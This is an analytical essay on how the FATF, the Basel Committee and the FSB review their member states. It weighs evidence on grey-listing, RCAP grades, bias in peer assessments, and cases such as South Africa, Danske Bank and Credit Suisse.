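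South Africa's government had until October 2022 to act on 67 recommendations. Parliament passed most of the necessary legislation late that year. One act amended five laws, partly to make companies and trusts record their beneficial owners, and another tightened the law on terrorist financing. The FATF still put South Africa on its grey list on 24 February 2023, because the country had few investigations and convictions to show. The listing came with an action plan that covered eight weaknesses in 22 items.

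By February 2025 South Africa had completed 20 of the items. The remaining two required it to investigate and prosecute more cases of complex money laundering and to pursue terrorist financing more actively. It completed those by June and received the visitors in July. In October the FATF removed it from the list, along with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria (FATF (2025)). South Africa had been on the list for 32 months, and almost six years had passed since the original visit.

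The order of events suggests that the pressure works best on legislation. The government pushed major laws through parliament in a few months, hoping to avoid the listing that followed. It needed far longer to show results in court, where it depended on police and prosecutors whose institutions had been damaged.

### Does listing drive money away?

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that the FATF's listings work because banks enforce them. She finds that banks moved resources away from listed states, which raised the cost of staying on the list, and that the listings significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing.

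The finding about laws does not by itself show that banks were responsible. States are often listed because they lack such laws, and their action plans include passing them. They might do so out of embarrassment, or because a regional body offered to help with the drafting. The lending data therefore matter more. Morse looked at what banks in each country owed to banks abroad, quarter by quarter from 2010 to 2015, and estimated that listing reduced this debt by about 14%. That would be a very large effect, since the median fall in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 was about 10%.

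Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned this. In a later, fuller version of their analysis, they reran Morse's model and found that gaps in the economic data had reduced it to ten countries. Removing the control variables barely changed the result for those ten, so they left the controls out, which let them include 135 countries. The estimated fall shrank to between 2% and 3%, which they could not distinguish from zero. When they instead kept the controls and filled the gaps with statistical estimates, they found a small rise, also indistinguishable from zero. They found no harm to foreign direct investment or World Bank aid either.

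Case-Ruchala and Nance suggest that a listing gives a bank little new information. Banks have to consult dozens of official lists, which often conflict, and they buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers from specialist companies. A statement that a whole country has "strategic deficiencies" is crude by comparison. But officials believe that listings are ruinous, and act accordingly. Case-Ruchala and Nance call this belief a "rational myth".

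Their analysis makes Morse's 14% look much too high, but it does not prove that the effect is zero. The margin of error around their estimate for 135 countries runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 1%, so a modest loss is still possible. The average could also hide serious damage to a few countries.

Studies of total capital flows do find losses, but their estimates differ widely. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold examined 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Because grey-listed countries tend to have other problems that also deter investors, they used machine learning to select which of many economic variables to control for. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

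*Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, finds a much smaller effect. In its main estimates, banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. A separate test compares inflows just before and just after the day the FATF announces its decision, and finds a fall of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Most of a country's other troubles stay the same over so short a period, so the listing probably caused the drop. Inflows recover only 40% to 70% of the loss once the country leaves the list, apparently because foreign banks that have closed accounts are slow to reopen them.

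For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, Kida and Paetzold's figure would mean $7.6 billion less in a year, and the newer estimates $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion less if the fall lasted all year. The lower range seems more believable, because the test based on publication dates gives a similar result and is less likely to reflect a country's existing problems. Even that would be a heavy penalty for a small economy, and a finance minister would be rational to fear it. The fear may also have effects that these studies miss. They compare a country before and after its listing, so they treat a law passed under threat of listing, like South Africa's, as something that happened without one.

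### Has the regime reduced crime?

The FATF has got many states to change their laws. By its own count in 2022, 76% of the countries assessed had satisfactorily put its Recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012, though many still struggled to use those laws effectively.

A field experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman suggests how wide that gap can be. They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking for a shell company that could hide its owner. The FATF's standards require such firms to verify the client's identity. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification, and 22% included no request for any identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under international pressure for years, followed the rules more often than firms in the rich countries that had written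 them. This suggests that outside pressure changed what firms in the havens do, and that a rich country's good laws are weak evidence of what happens there in practice.

Even when firms follow the rules, this only helps if criminals end up with less money or commit fewer crimes. Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, argued in the journal *Policy Design and Practice* in 2020 that the rules have almost no effect on criminals. In the global figures he compared, criminals make about $3 trillion a year, the authorities recover about $3 billion of it, and banks and other businesses spend about $300 billion on compliance. On these figures, criminals keep 99.9% of their income, and businesses spend about $100 for every dollar recovered. Pol also objected that governments and the FATF judge success by how well countries carry out the rules, and rarely by the effect on crime.

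Defenders of the regime can reasonably dispute the figures. Nobody can observe criminal income directly, and Pol's total builds on a very rough UN estimate for 2009. Drug dealers spend much of what they earn on supplies, wages and living expenses, so much of the $3 trillion never becomes wealth that a court could seize. Figures for compliance costs come largely from surveys of firms, and banks would do some of the spending anyway, because they want to know their customers for commercial reasons and to prevent fraud.

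But the share recovered would be small even if these figures were far off. If criminals earned only a third as much as Pol assumed and the authorities recovered ten times as much, the share would still be 3%. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits, roughly ten times Pol's rate for the world.

A better reply is that the rules shouldn't be judged by how much money is recovered. The FATF describes the aim as detecting, preventing and punishing money laundering (FATF), and when a criminal gives up a scheme for fear of detection, there is no money to confiscate. Bank reports also help the police trace people in cases of fraud, trafficking or terrorism, where a conviction may matter more than the sum involved. These benefits are real in individual cases, but their total size is unknown because nobody knows how much laundering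 there would be without the rules. If the rules had made laundering much harder, professional launderers should be charging more for it, but there is no reliable long-term record of their fees.

Pol seems right that the authorities recover very little and that the FATF does not measure its effect on crime, but this does not show that there is no effect. The action plans have the same limitation as the ratings. Countries must show more investigations, prosecutions and seizures, all of which a determined government can produce. These figures could also rise either because the police are working harder or because there is more laundering to find. A country can therefore complete every item on its plan, as South Africa did, without anybody knowing whether its criminals find it harder to hide their money.

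The FATF has begun to address the complaint about asset recovery, at least. It tightened its Recommendations on confiscation in 2023, and the plenary that removed South Africa from the grey list also approved new guidance to help countries recover criminal assets.

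## How do the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board check their members?

The Basel Committee's assessors look only at a country's rules, whereas FATF assessors also look at how its police and courts apply them. This narrower scope makes the Basel findings more precise, but it leaves out much of what determines whether a bank survives. The FSB reviews its members more loosely and on a wider range of topics, and it makes recommendations instead of giving grades.

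A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have at stake, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A capital standard, like the 1988 accord, sets a minimum for the ratio of this capital to the bank's assets, weighted by risk:

$$\text{capital ratio} = \frac{\text{capital}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}}$$

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the committee wrote stricter standards, called Basel III. The last parts, published between 2017 and 2020, mostly change how banks calculate the bottom half of this fraction. Large banks may use their own models for this, which tend to make assets look safer than the committee's standard method does. Under a new "output floor", a bank's total can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

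### A year spent comparing texts

The Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes the RCAP, the committee's programme for comparing members' rules with its standards. An assessment takes about a year. As at the FATF, the country under review first assesses its own rules, in this case against the Basel text. The committee's secretary general chooses a team leader, usually a committee member or somebody of similar rank, and the secretariat recruits the assessors from other members' agencies. Reviewing one country's rules on risk-weighted assets takes six assessors and a leader. Four assessors and a leader can review several countries at once on the leverage ratio, a simpler standard that requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, regardless of risk.

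The team leader and the country agree on a sample of banks, which normally covers at least 60% of the assets of all banks subject to the standard. The assessors then go through the standard line by line. One assessor marks every national provision that is not clearly compliant, and a second strikes out differences in wording that would not matter in practice. The country gets the shortened list and can respond with explanations or data. Most of this is desk work, but the team may visit if the leader thinks it necessary, and it may meet banks without their regulators present.

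The assessors then work out how much each deviation matters. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of capital and, under the Basel rules, €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, which gives a ratio of 10%. If its country lets it count €20 billion of those assets at half their weight, the total falls to €90 billion and the bank reports a ratio of 11.1% without having raised any capital. The assessors estimate this effect for the banks in the sample and consider whether a deviation that is harmless today could become important within three years. They use their judgement where they cannot quantify the effect, for example when a country has left out a rule on how banks must manage their models.

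The team then grades each component of the standard and the country's rules as a whole:

| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations on financial stability or on fair competition between countries' banks |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant ("materially non-compliant" until October 2025) | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

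The committee said it renamed the third grade for "greater clarity". The new name sounds milder, and a reader who saw only the word "partially" would be unlikely to guess that the deviations had a significant effect. The committee seems aware of the problem, because its press releases are now supposed to explain where the grade falls on the scale.

Three or four officials from outside the team review the draft, mainly to check that the grades are in proportion to the findings. The whole committee must then approve the report, by consensus if possible. If members still disagree at the meeting, the minority's views go into a footnote. The country under review may comment but takes no part in the decision. A government therefore has much less power over its own grade than over a sentence in an IPCC summary.

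A member can still improve its grade by changing its rules before a cut-off date about three months before publication. *은행 과도한 빚 막는 한국의 자본규제가 국제 평가서 최고 등급 받았다* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean edition of HuffPost, reports that South Korea did this during the first round of leverage-ratio reviews, which also covered Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland. The assessors pointed out gaps, the regulator amended its detailed rules, and in October 2026 South Korea received the top grade on every component. According to the headline, it did better than Britain and Canada.

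### What the assessors do not look at

RCAP assessors do not check whether banks follow the rules or whether supervisors would notice if they didn't. The handbook excludes the effectiveness of supervision, which the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank review separately. A large bank can therefore collapse in a country with excellent rules, as Credit Suisse did in Switzerland in 2023.

Banks can also get different results from identical rules. In 2013 the committee published an exercise in which 32 large banks used their own models to assess the same set of borrowers. Most results were fairly close, but the outliers differed enough to move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points. That is as large as many deviations an RCAP team would call material, and comparing legal texts would not have revealed it.

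The RCAP was also meant to cover such differences, through separate studies of the ratios that banks calculate. According to the Basel Committee (2026), these studies have to wait until members have fully implemented the newest rules on risk-weighted assets. For now, the committee mostly has information about its members' written rules.

### How the United States and the European Union fared

In December 2014 the Basel Committee published its assessments of the two largest banking systems outside Asia, one of them the United States. Mark Branson, the head of the Swiss financial regulator, led the American review with seven experts from China, Japan, the European Commission and four European countries. The team visited twice and used data and calculations from the American agencies to judge how much each deviation from the Basel rules mattered. *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014)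 graded the United States largely compliant overall and at least largely compliant on 11 of 13 components. It graded the country materially non-compliant on the other two, which were securitisation (loans bundled together and sold as securities) and the standard method for market risk (the risk of losses on what a bank trades).

On 18 November 2014, when the committee's review was almost finished, American regulators proposed changes to their rules on banks' internal models. The committee extended the cut-off date to the end of the month, and the report acknowledges that the grade for that component would otherwise have been lower. Under the 2025 handbook, only final rules count, so a proposal would not have been enough.

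The European Union was graded materially non-compliant overall. Of its 14 components, 12 were compliant or largely compliant. Its rules on banks' internal models were materially non-compliant, and its rules on counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a derivatives deal cannot pay, were non-compliant. The EU had exempted banks' deals with most non-financial companies, governments and pension funds from a capital charge for part of this risk. Both overall results fit a guideline in the current handbook that a country's overall grade should be at most one notch above the grade of its worst component.

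The two governments responded differently, but less so than it appears. The American agencies adopted their changes on internal models in 2015. They had also agreed to consider changing their market-risk rules "as expeditiously as possible" once the committee had revised its own. The committee published its revised standard in January 2019, but the agencies did not propose an American version until July 2023. The EU kept its exemption even when it rewrote its banking law in 2024. It had meanwhile extended a discount, not provided for in the Basel standards, on the capital that banks need for loans to smaller firms.

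A bad grade seems able to get a technical omission corrected, especially when the correction comes in time to improve the grade. It has had much less effect where a government deviated on purpose. Ending the exemption would have cost money for European companies that use derivatives to protect themselves against changes in interest or exchange rates, and lawmakers cared more about those companies than about the Basel Committee's opinion.

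### How far members have adopted Basel III

The final parts of Basel III were due on 1 January 2023. By 30 September 2026, according to the Basel Committee, three quarters of members had published all the necessary rules, and the rules were fully in force in 47%, apparently nine members out of 19. (The committee counts the EU as one member and leaves out Russia, which has not updated its progress since September 2021.) The output floor and the new standards for credit and operational risk were in force in about 85% of members, but the market-risk standard was in force in only a little over 40%. With few exceptions, members have announced that their banks must apply all the rules by April 2027.

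The main exception is the United States. In July 2023 its three federal banking agencies proposed rules that they estimated would raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16%, and the banks campaigned hard against the proposal. The agencies withdrew it in March 2026 and issued three new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank. Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Bowman*, that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to approve the final rules by the end of the month. Even if it does, the United States will have adopted them almost four years late.

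The committee now has one automatic response to such delays. A member that has not published final rules on risk-weighted assets by 1 January 2028 gets a temporary grade of non-compliant without a review. The committee expects to publish its first ordinary review of these rules, on Hong Kong, at the end of 2026. It expects to publish those on the United States and the EU in the second quarter of 2029 and the last in 2030, more than twelve years after it agreed on the main text.

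### Form and substance

Banks complain that the reviews punish harmless differences. In *Modernizing the Basel Committee's RCAP* (2025), Carney, of the American Bankers Association, argues that the United States requires more capital than most countries and gets no credit for it. His main example is securitisation. The Basel standard at the time used credit agencies' ratings to measure a security's risk, but after the crisis Congress had forbidden American regulators to rely on such ratings. The regulators wrote a formula instead, which on average required more capital than the Basel method. Carney says the 2014 team marked the United States down because this formula departed from the Basel text, not because of its results.

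The 2014 report appears to contradict him, since it records that the formula led to materially lower risk-weighted assets than the Basel standard for some large American banks. Both can be true, because the average across banks can be high even when some banks' figures are low. But a minimum standard is supposed to hold for each bank, because one bank's caution does not keep another from failing.

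Carney's wider complaint is about requirements that go beyond Basel, such as tougher stress tests and extra capital for the largest banks. The handbook, published six months after his article, partly addresses this complaint. Assessors must put "substance over form". They may start with a word-for-word comparison, but must then ask whether a difference would lead to a substantially different outcome. The outside reviewers must give an opinion on whether the team has done this. But assessors still may not use a stricter rule in one place to make up for a weaker one elsewhere.

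That ban is easy to defend on grounds of financial stability. If a country sets too low a risk weight on one kind of asset, its banks have a reason to buy more of it, even if their overall capital requirement is higher. Governments can also withdraw the stricter rules later. In late 2025 American regulators loosened one of the rules on Carney's list, an additional leverage requirement for the largest banks, and a grade that had relied on it would have become out of date. The banks have a better case on fair competition, which the grades are also meant to measure, because an American bank that must hold more total capital than its foreign rivals gains little advantage from one lenient formula.

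### How the FSB reviews its members

FSB members also promise to undergo peer review, but the FSB has no single text to compare their rules with. Its country reviews usually come two or three years after the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess a country's financial system, and they examine what the authorities have done about a few of the main recommendations. The government answers a questionnaire, a small team of officials from other members and the secretariat discusses the answers with it, and a committee of members debates the draft report before publication. Other reviews compare all members on one subject, such as bankers' pay or deposit insurance. One such review, in October 2025, found significant gaps and inconsistencies in how countries regulate crypto-assets.

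Country reviews end with recommendations, which the government is free to ignore. The 2013 review of the United States recommended more uniform regulation of insurance, if necessary by giving the federal government more powers. The states still regulate most insurance. Since the FSB does not grade countries, readers can't easily tell from a report whether one government has done worse than another. The reviews do have an advantage over the RCAP, because a team that isn't tied to the text of a standard can look at how supervisors work and whether the authorities would know what to do with a failing bank.

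The FSB also monitors its members' progress on the reforms that the G20 agreed after the crisis. It relies mostly on members' self-reports and on information from standard-setters, including the Basel Committee's figures on Basel III, and publishes tables showing which reforms each country has adopted. A country can get a good entry in these tables for passing a rule, even if nobody enforces it.

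In 2025 the FSB began a review of this monitoring under Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair and former head of supervision at the Federal Reserve. The interim report, published that October, found that the reforms had made the financial system more resilient, but that many remained incomplete or uneven across countries. It did not establish whether monitoring had made governments carry out the reforms any faster, which is hard to determine when every member is monitored in much the same way.

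### Why would a government comply?

Both bodies can publish reports on their members, but neither can fine them or has anything like the FATF's grey list. The threat of publication seems to work best before the report appears, while officials can still fix a rule quietly and avoid a bad grade, as South Korean officials did. It is weaker once a government has decided to accept the embarrassment.

Investors might add to the pressure, since they want to know whether a bank's reported ratio is comparable to a foreign competitor's. But they can already see which rules a bank uses, and they can learn little about any one bank from its country's grade. EU banks continued to raise money abroad after the EU received its grade in 2014, and other countries continued to admit them.

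Reciprocity has a better record. In January 1987 the American and British authorities agreed on a common capital standard and made clear that foreign banks in their markets might have to meet it. Japan, whose banks operated with much less capital but needed access to New York and London, joined the negotiations within months, and the Basel accord followed in 1988. Some of this leverage remains in national law. The EU, for instance, gives its own banks easier terms for lending to banks in countries whose regulation it considers equivalent. It makes that judgement itself and does not have to follow an RCAP grade.

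The same motive can slow everybody down when a large member hesitates. If regulators apply a strict standard before the United States does, they put their own banks at a disadvantage on Wall Street. Britain postponed most of the final Basel III rules to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans, and the EU has twice postponed its market-risk rules to protect its banks' competitive position. In April 2026 British regulators were still studying the American and EU proposals before completing their own rules on market-risk models (Devasabai, 2026, *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*).

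## How reliable are states' judgements of one another?

Governments change their laws to improve a grade, so it matters whether the grade is right. A second, independent team of assessors should give the same grade. The grade shouldn't depend on the country's power or alliances. If the grades measure something useful, countries with good grades should have less money laundering or sounder banks. Researchers have studied favouritism a good deal, outcomes somewhat less, and consistency hardly at all.

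### Would a second team give the same grade?

Nobody knows how reliable these judgements are, because the FATF and the Basel Committee send one team to review a country, and no published study seems to have given two teams the same evidence and compared their grades. Two teams would probably agree more often on whether a law makes banks keep records for five years than on whether a country convicts money launderers "to a large extent", because for the latter they must first decide how many convictions would be enough.

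Two teams assessing the same country might not examine the same things. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, assessors choose which areas to concentrate on before they visit, taking account of the threats the country faces, its type of economy and the size of its financial sector. This is sensible, since casinos matter more in Macau than in Finland, but it is another judgement on which teams could differ.

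Comparing the FATF's grades with other ratings does little to show whether the grades are reliable. Littrell (2021), in *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments*, reports that different rankings of countries' anti-money-laundering (AML) controls agree poorly, and that the FATF's grades are negatively correlated with the US State Department's list of major money-laundering countries. But that list includes 34 of the 37 independent countries in the Americas, so the disagreement may reflect problems with the list more than problems with the FATF's grades.

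### Do states go easy on their friends?

The best evidence comes from the UN's human rights review, the Universal Periodic Review. Each member state presents its record, diplomats from any other state may recommend changes, and the reviewed state announces which recommendations it accepts. Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions. They scored each one from 1 (praise, or a request for very little) to 3 (a demand that the state change its behaviour). They measured how close two states were by their UN votes, military alliances, arms sales and aid, and adjusted for how harshly each state tends to criticise others and how much criticism it tends to attract.

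States were more likely to speak at the reviews of countries that voted like them, but their recommendations were milder. An increase of one standard deviation in closeness lowered the average severity of a state's recommendations by a modest 0.13 points on the three-point scale. When friendly states did criticise, the reviewed state accepted their recommendations more often than similar ones from other states. Terman and Voeten suggest that a government can dismiss a rival's criticism as hostility, but has to take a partner's seriously if it wants to keep the partnership.

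The motive for leniency surely exists in financial reviews too, since the same governments take part and want to keep their allies. But they have fewer opportunities to act on it. A diplomat in Geneva speaks for one country and can choose the subject and tone, whereas an FATF assessor works in a multinational team and must grade every item and defend each grade against a written standard. Governments also have a motive for severity that hardly exists in human rights reviews, because a lenient banking rule in one country gives its banks an advantage over everyone else's. The finding about friends' criticism carries over less well, because an FATF or Basel report represents the whole membership, so the reviewed government can't easily treat it as a message from one partner.

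Alliances are easier to see when the FATF decides which countries to list. In February 2018, according to press reports, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey resisted an American-led attempt to put Pakistan on the grey list. They slowed the decision, but China and Saudi Arabia soon gave way, and the FATF listed Pakistan that June.

*Peer Review in Financial Integrity Matters* (Carraro and Jongen, 2020) draws on surveys and interviews with officials from several review systems, conducted for a project led by Thomas Conzelmann of Maastricht University. The project found that some reviews put much more pressure on governments than others, and that neither the policy area nor the organisation in charge explained the difference, so a technical subject does not by itself make a review tough.

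The rules of these reviews differ a great deal. In the UN's review of its anti-corruption convention, the reviewed state has a say over its final report, the other members never discuss that report together, and the state may keep the full text secret. By 2020 a little over half of the reviewed states had published theirs. In the OECD's working group on bribery, every member except the reviewed state must agree on the report, which the OECD then publishes. Carraro and Jongen conclude that members put more pressure on a government when they can all see its results. But their surveys record how officials experience that pressure, which doesn't show that the reviews are accurate, because an inaccurate grade can also put officials under a great deal of pressure.

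### Do the grades favour rich and powerful countries?

Littrell, an official at the Central Bank of The Bahamas writing in a personal capacity, ranked the 106 countries and territories that had received a fourth-round FATF evaluation by April 2021. The United States came 77th for its laws but 4th for effectiveness, and Australia, New Zealand and Canada showed the same pattern. Small islands showed the reverse. The Cayman Islands came 4th for its laws and 74th for effectiveness, and Vanuatu came 9th and 102nd.

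Large and rich countries generally do better, so Littrell used a regression to separate the effects of size and wealth from those of other characteristics. The regression covered the 61 countries and territories in the sample that he classed as having a white or a black majority. The table shows how far each characteristic moved a country in the ranking of 106. The last column also controls for how good the country's laws were.

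| Characteristic | Rank for laws | Rank for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Being the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand | 57 places worse | 18 places better (could be chance) |
| Being a small island | 19 places better (could be chance) | 20 places worse |
| Having a black majority | 8 places worse (could be chance) | 22 places worse |

Littrell's own figures give little support to his conclusion that the effectiveness grades have a very large bias in favour of the four English-speaking countries. In the same regression, each place lost in the ranking for laws lowers a country's effectiveness ranking by about 0.27 places. The four countries' poor legal grades should therefore have lowered them by about 15 places (57 × 0.27), and they did 18 places better than that. The net advantage is only three places, so their effectiveness is roughly what one would expect of large, rich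 countries. Their poor legal grades do need explaining, but favouritism would be an odd explanation.

The results for small islands and black-majority countries are harder to dismiss because they appear in the effectiveness grades, where assessors have the most discretion, but not in the legal grades. However, the regression leaves out the quality of a country's police and courts and the size of its offshore banking business, which on a small island may be far more than a few dozen officials can supervise. Littrell also concedes that critics could fairly accuse him of "data torture" for fitting so many variables to 61 cases.

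He therefore looked for evidence that did not come from the FATF. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, who ran the experiment with shell companies, had also asked banks around the world to open accounts, and they gave him their results for 87 countries before publication. Only one of the 14 black-majority countries was in the worst quarter when ranked by the share of banks willing to open an account without proper documents. In the FATF's effectiveness ranking, 15 of 23 black-majority countries were in the worst quarter. In eight countries, none of the banks that replied asked for the proper documents, and four of those countries were founding members of the FATF.

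This is the best evidence that the effectiveness grades are unfair to some countries, but it covers only part of what the grades measure. A country's banks may check their customers carefully while its prosecutors never bring a case. Poverty also explains some of the pattern. *No Country for Dirty Money* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) examined ratings from two rounds covering almost every country and found that wealth and population were the main predictors. A country with twice the income per person scored about 0.16 to 0.27 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. That could reflect bias or the cost of good supervisors and financial investigators.

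Littrell also noticed that none of the 19 places on the grey list in April 2021 was an FATF member. Turkey joined the list that October and South Africa in 2023, so membership does not fully protect a country. But non-members are at a disadvantage because, according to Littrell, they typically learn of changes to their draft grades only after the FATF has decided on them.

### Do good grades predict good outcomes?

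Fracassi and colleagues come closest to testing the reliability of the FATF's judgements. Because the FATF sets the order of evaluations years ahead, they could compare each country under evaluation with five similar countries that were not. Evaluated countries detected 31% more cases of money laundering. The study found no measurable change in fraud, human trafficking, drug prices or overdoses over the four years after the report, but four years may be too short, and crime statistics are poor. It also measures only the effect of being evaluated, so it can't show whether countries with high grades have less laundering than countries with low ones.

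A country's FATF grades seem to go out of date fastest in the first few years after an evaluation. The average legal grade rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points between the evaluation and the follow-up report three years later, but by only 0.07 in the roughly seven years before the next evaluation. Part of the difference may come from the standards, which became stricter between rounds, but governments seem to do most of their reforming while the FATF is monitoring them.

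For banks there is a more direct test, though not of RCAP grades. The Basel Committee also publishes Core Principles on how supervisors should work, and staff of the IMF and the World Bank grade countries on them. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness*, compared these grades with the condition of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured each bank's condition by its Z-score:

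$$Z = \frac{\text{return on assets} + \text{capital as a share of assets}}{\text{standard deviation of return on assets}}$$

A bank's Z-score is the number of standard deviations its profits would have to fall below their average to wipe out its capital. A bank that earns an average of 1% on its assets, has capital worth 9% of them and has profits with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points has a Z-score of 5. If the grades predicted soundness, banks in well-graded countries would have higher Z-scores. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache found no robust relationship between grades and Z-scores, either for the overall grade or for any single principle.

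An earlier study, *Banking on the Principles* (Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel, 2008), had found one exception. Banks had better financial strength ratings from the credit rating agency Moody's in countries that scored well on the principles about providing information. That might mean that openness makes banks safer, or only that Moody's gives higher ratings to banks it has more information about. Countries often tighten supervision after a crisis, when their banks are still weak, so the absence of other effects does not show that supervision is useless. But an investor could not have used the grades to pick out safe banks.

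RCAP grades vary too little for the same test to work. Almost every member received one of the top two grades for its risk-based capital rules, with the EU as the exception.

### Danske Bank in Estonia

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, acquired an Estonian business in 2007 that served many customers from Russia and other former Soviet states. The bank's own inquiry reported in 2018 that about €200 billion had passed through these foreign customers' accounts between 2007 and 2015, and that it expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious. That averages more than €20 billion a year, roughly the size of Estonia's economy.

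In 2014 Moneyval, the FATF-style regional body that evaluates Estonia, gave a broadly favourable account of the country's controls against money laundering. That same year, the Estonian supervisor's inspectors found serious violations at Danske Bank's Estonian branch. In 2019, when the scandal was public knowledge, the Basel AML Index, a private ranking that relies partly on FATF evaluations, still listed Estonia as the least risky of 125 countries.

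The FATF was harder on Denmark. Its team visited in November 2016, and its August 2017 report gave the country poor grades for supervision and for its banks' precautions. These criticisms fit what went wrong at Danske, but they came after the branch had shut down the business involved.

Evaluators do not audit individual banks, so they could not fairly be expected to find a particular set of false customers. But payments on the scale of a country's economy are a feature of its financial system, and the Estonian evaluation should have treated them as a major danger. Evaluating each country separately made this harder. Moneyval evaluated Estonia and the FATF evaluated Denmark, while the problem was in a Danish bank's branch in Estonia. The two countries' supervisors later disagreed about which of them should have stopped it.

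In 2019 the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, investigated whether the two supervisors had broken EU law. That April its voting board, which consists of the heads of national supervisors, rejected a draft finding that the two had done so.

### Credit Suisse

In June 2013 an RCAP team graded Switzerland's capital rules compliant, the top grade. Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, still met those rules at the end of 2022, with a main capital ratio of 14.1%. By then it had been through years of scandals and losses, and customers had withdrawn CHF 138 billion of deposits in three months. The Swiss government arranged its sale to UBS in March 2023.

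The RCAP team does not seem to have made a mistake. It compared Swiss rules with the Basel text, and they matched. The failures were in the bank's management, its customers' confidence and, according to a Swiss parliamentary inquiry that reported in December 2024, some of the supervision. The inquiry criticised FINMA, the Swiss regulator, for a concession in 2017 that made the group's parent bank look better capitalised than it was. An RCAP review would not have caught this, because FINMA granted the concession four years after the team's review and to one bank, while the Basel standards apply mainly to a banking group as a whole.

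The grade was therefore accurate but nearly useless as a warning. In early 2024, a year after Credit Suisse collapsed, the FSB published its own review of Switzerland, which recommended more staff and stronger powers for FINMA.

### Do paid staff judge better?

The IMF and the World Bank assess countries with their own employees and hired experts, who don't have to return to a national ministry that may be reviewed next. That ought to make them more consistent and less likely to favour friends. The IMF's 2019 assessment of Switzerland covered what the RCAP had left out. It recommended that FINMA do more inspections itself and rely less on auditors whom the banks chose and paid. But it also described the financial system as resilient and did not predict the collapse of Credit Suisse.

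For money laundering, it should be possible to compare assessments by national officials directly with those by IMF staff, because the IMF leads some evaluations under the FATF's method, as it did in South Africa. The closest existing work is the Center on Law and Globalization's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), an independent study of the IMF's third-round assessments, based on documents and on interviews at both organisations. It did not compare the IMF's reports with a matched set by national officials. Whichever body led the evaluation, evaluators generally made few attempts to collect good evidence on laundering or to analyse the statistics they were given.

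Paid staff also face political pressure. The IMF's own evaluation office reported in 2011 that, in the years before the financial crisis, many staff felt they could not criticise the largest shareholder countries freely. The United States had not yet undergone a full IMF assessment of its financial system when the crisis began. In 2021 the World Bank abandoned *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries' business regulations, after an outside investigation found that staff, under pressure from the bank's leaders, had altered data to improve China's position.

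The Core Principles grades do not predict bank soundness, even though IMF and World Bank staff helped produce them. Replacing national officials with employees would therefore probably not make grades much better at predicting trouble. It might still reduce favours between neighbouring countries, but there is no good evidence on how much.

### Do the safeguards work?

Review bodies try to limit bias by mixing nationalities in each team, having outsiders check drafts for consistency, and publishing the reasons for each grade. Researchers have carefully tested one part of this in the OECD's peer reviews of foreign aid donors, in which two donor countries examine a third. The secretariat proposes the examiners, but a donor that wanted an easy review could lobby for friendly ones.

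Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg (2022), in *Who Reviews Whom, Where and Why*, studied 516 reviews of aid donors between 1962 and 2020. They found that donors were no more likely to get examiners who were their strategic or ideological partners. The secretariat's ordinary criteria, such as a shared language and not using the same examiners twice in a row, explained the choices better. Donors had more success in influencing where the examiners went. Since 1996, their strategic interests have played some part in deciding which aid-receiving country the team visits to see projects. A secretariat can thus keep the choice of examiners fairly free of political influence while the reviewed government still affects what they see.

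The results may not fully apply to the FATF, where governments have more reason to lobby because a bad report can harm a country far more than a bad aid review. But selective evidence is at least as serious a problem there, because the government under review supplies the sample cases and most of the statistics. Information from outside government could help to correct for this. Carraro and Jongen found that participants considered reviews fairer and better informed when civil society groups contributed. The UNCAC Coalition, a network of anti-corruption campaigners, says in its *Paper on good practices of anti corruption monitoring mechanisms* (2026) that the FATF's reviews and several others still have weaknesses in both civil society participation and access to information.

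Publishing reasons lets outsiders check the grades. Littrell could not have done his analysis on the UN's anti-corruption reviews, where ranking is forbidden and many full reports are unpublished. There is no comparable evidence on the FATF's cross-checks of draft reports, which might correct biased grades or might give well-connected countries another chance to argue for higher ones. If the FATF published the assessors' original grades beside the final ones, researchers could find out what effect the cross-checks have.

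## How do the standards reach states with little capacity to regulate?

Most jurisdictions that have promised to follow the FATF's standards are not members, and the nine FATF-style regional bodies evaluate them. According to the FATF's annual report for 2023–24, these bodies had carried out nearly 80% of the mutual evaluations in the round then ending.

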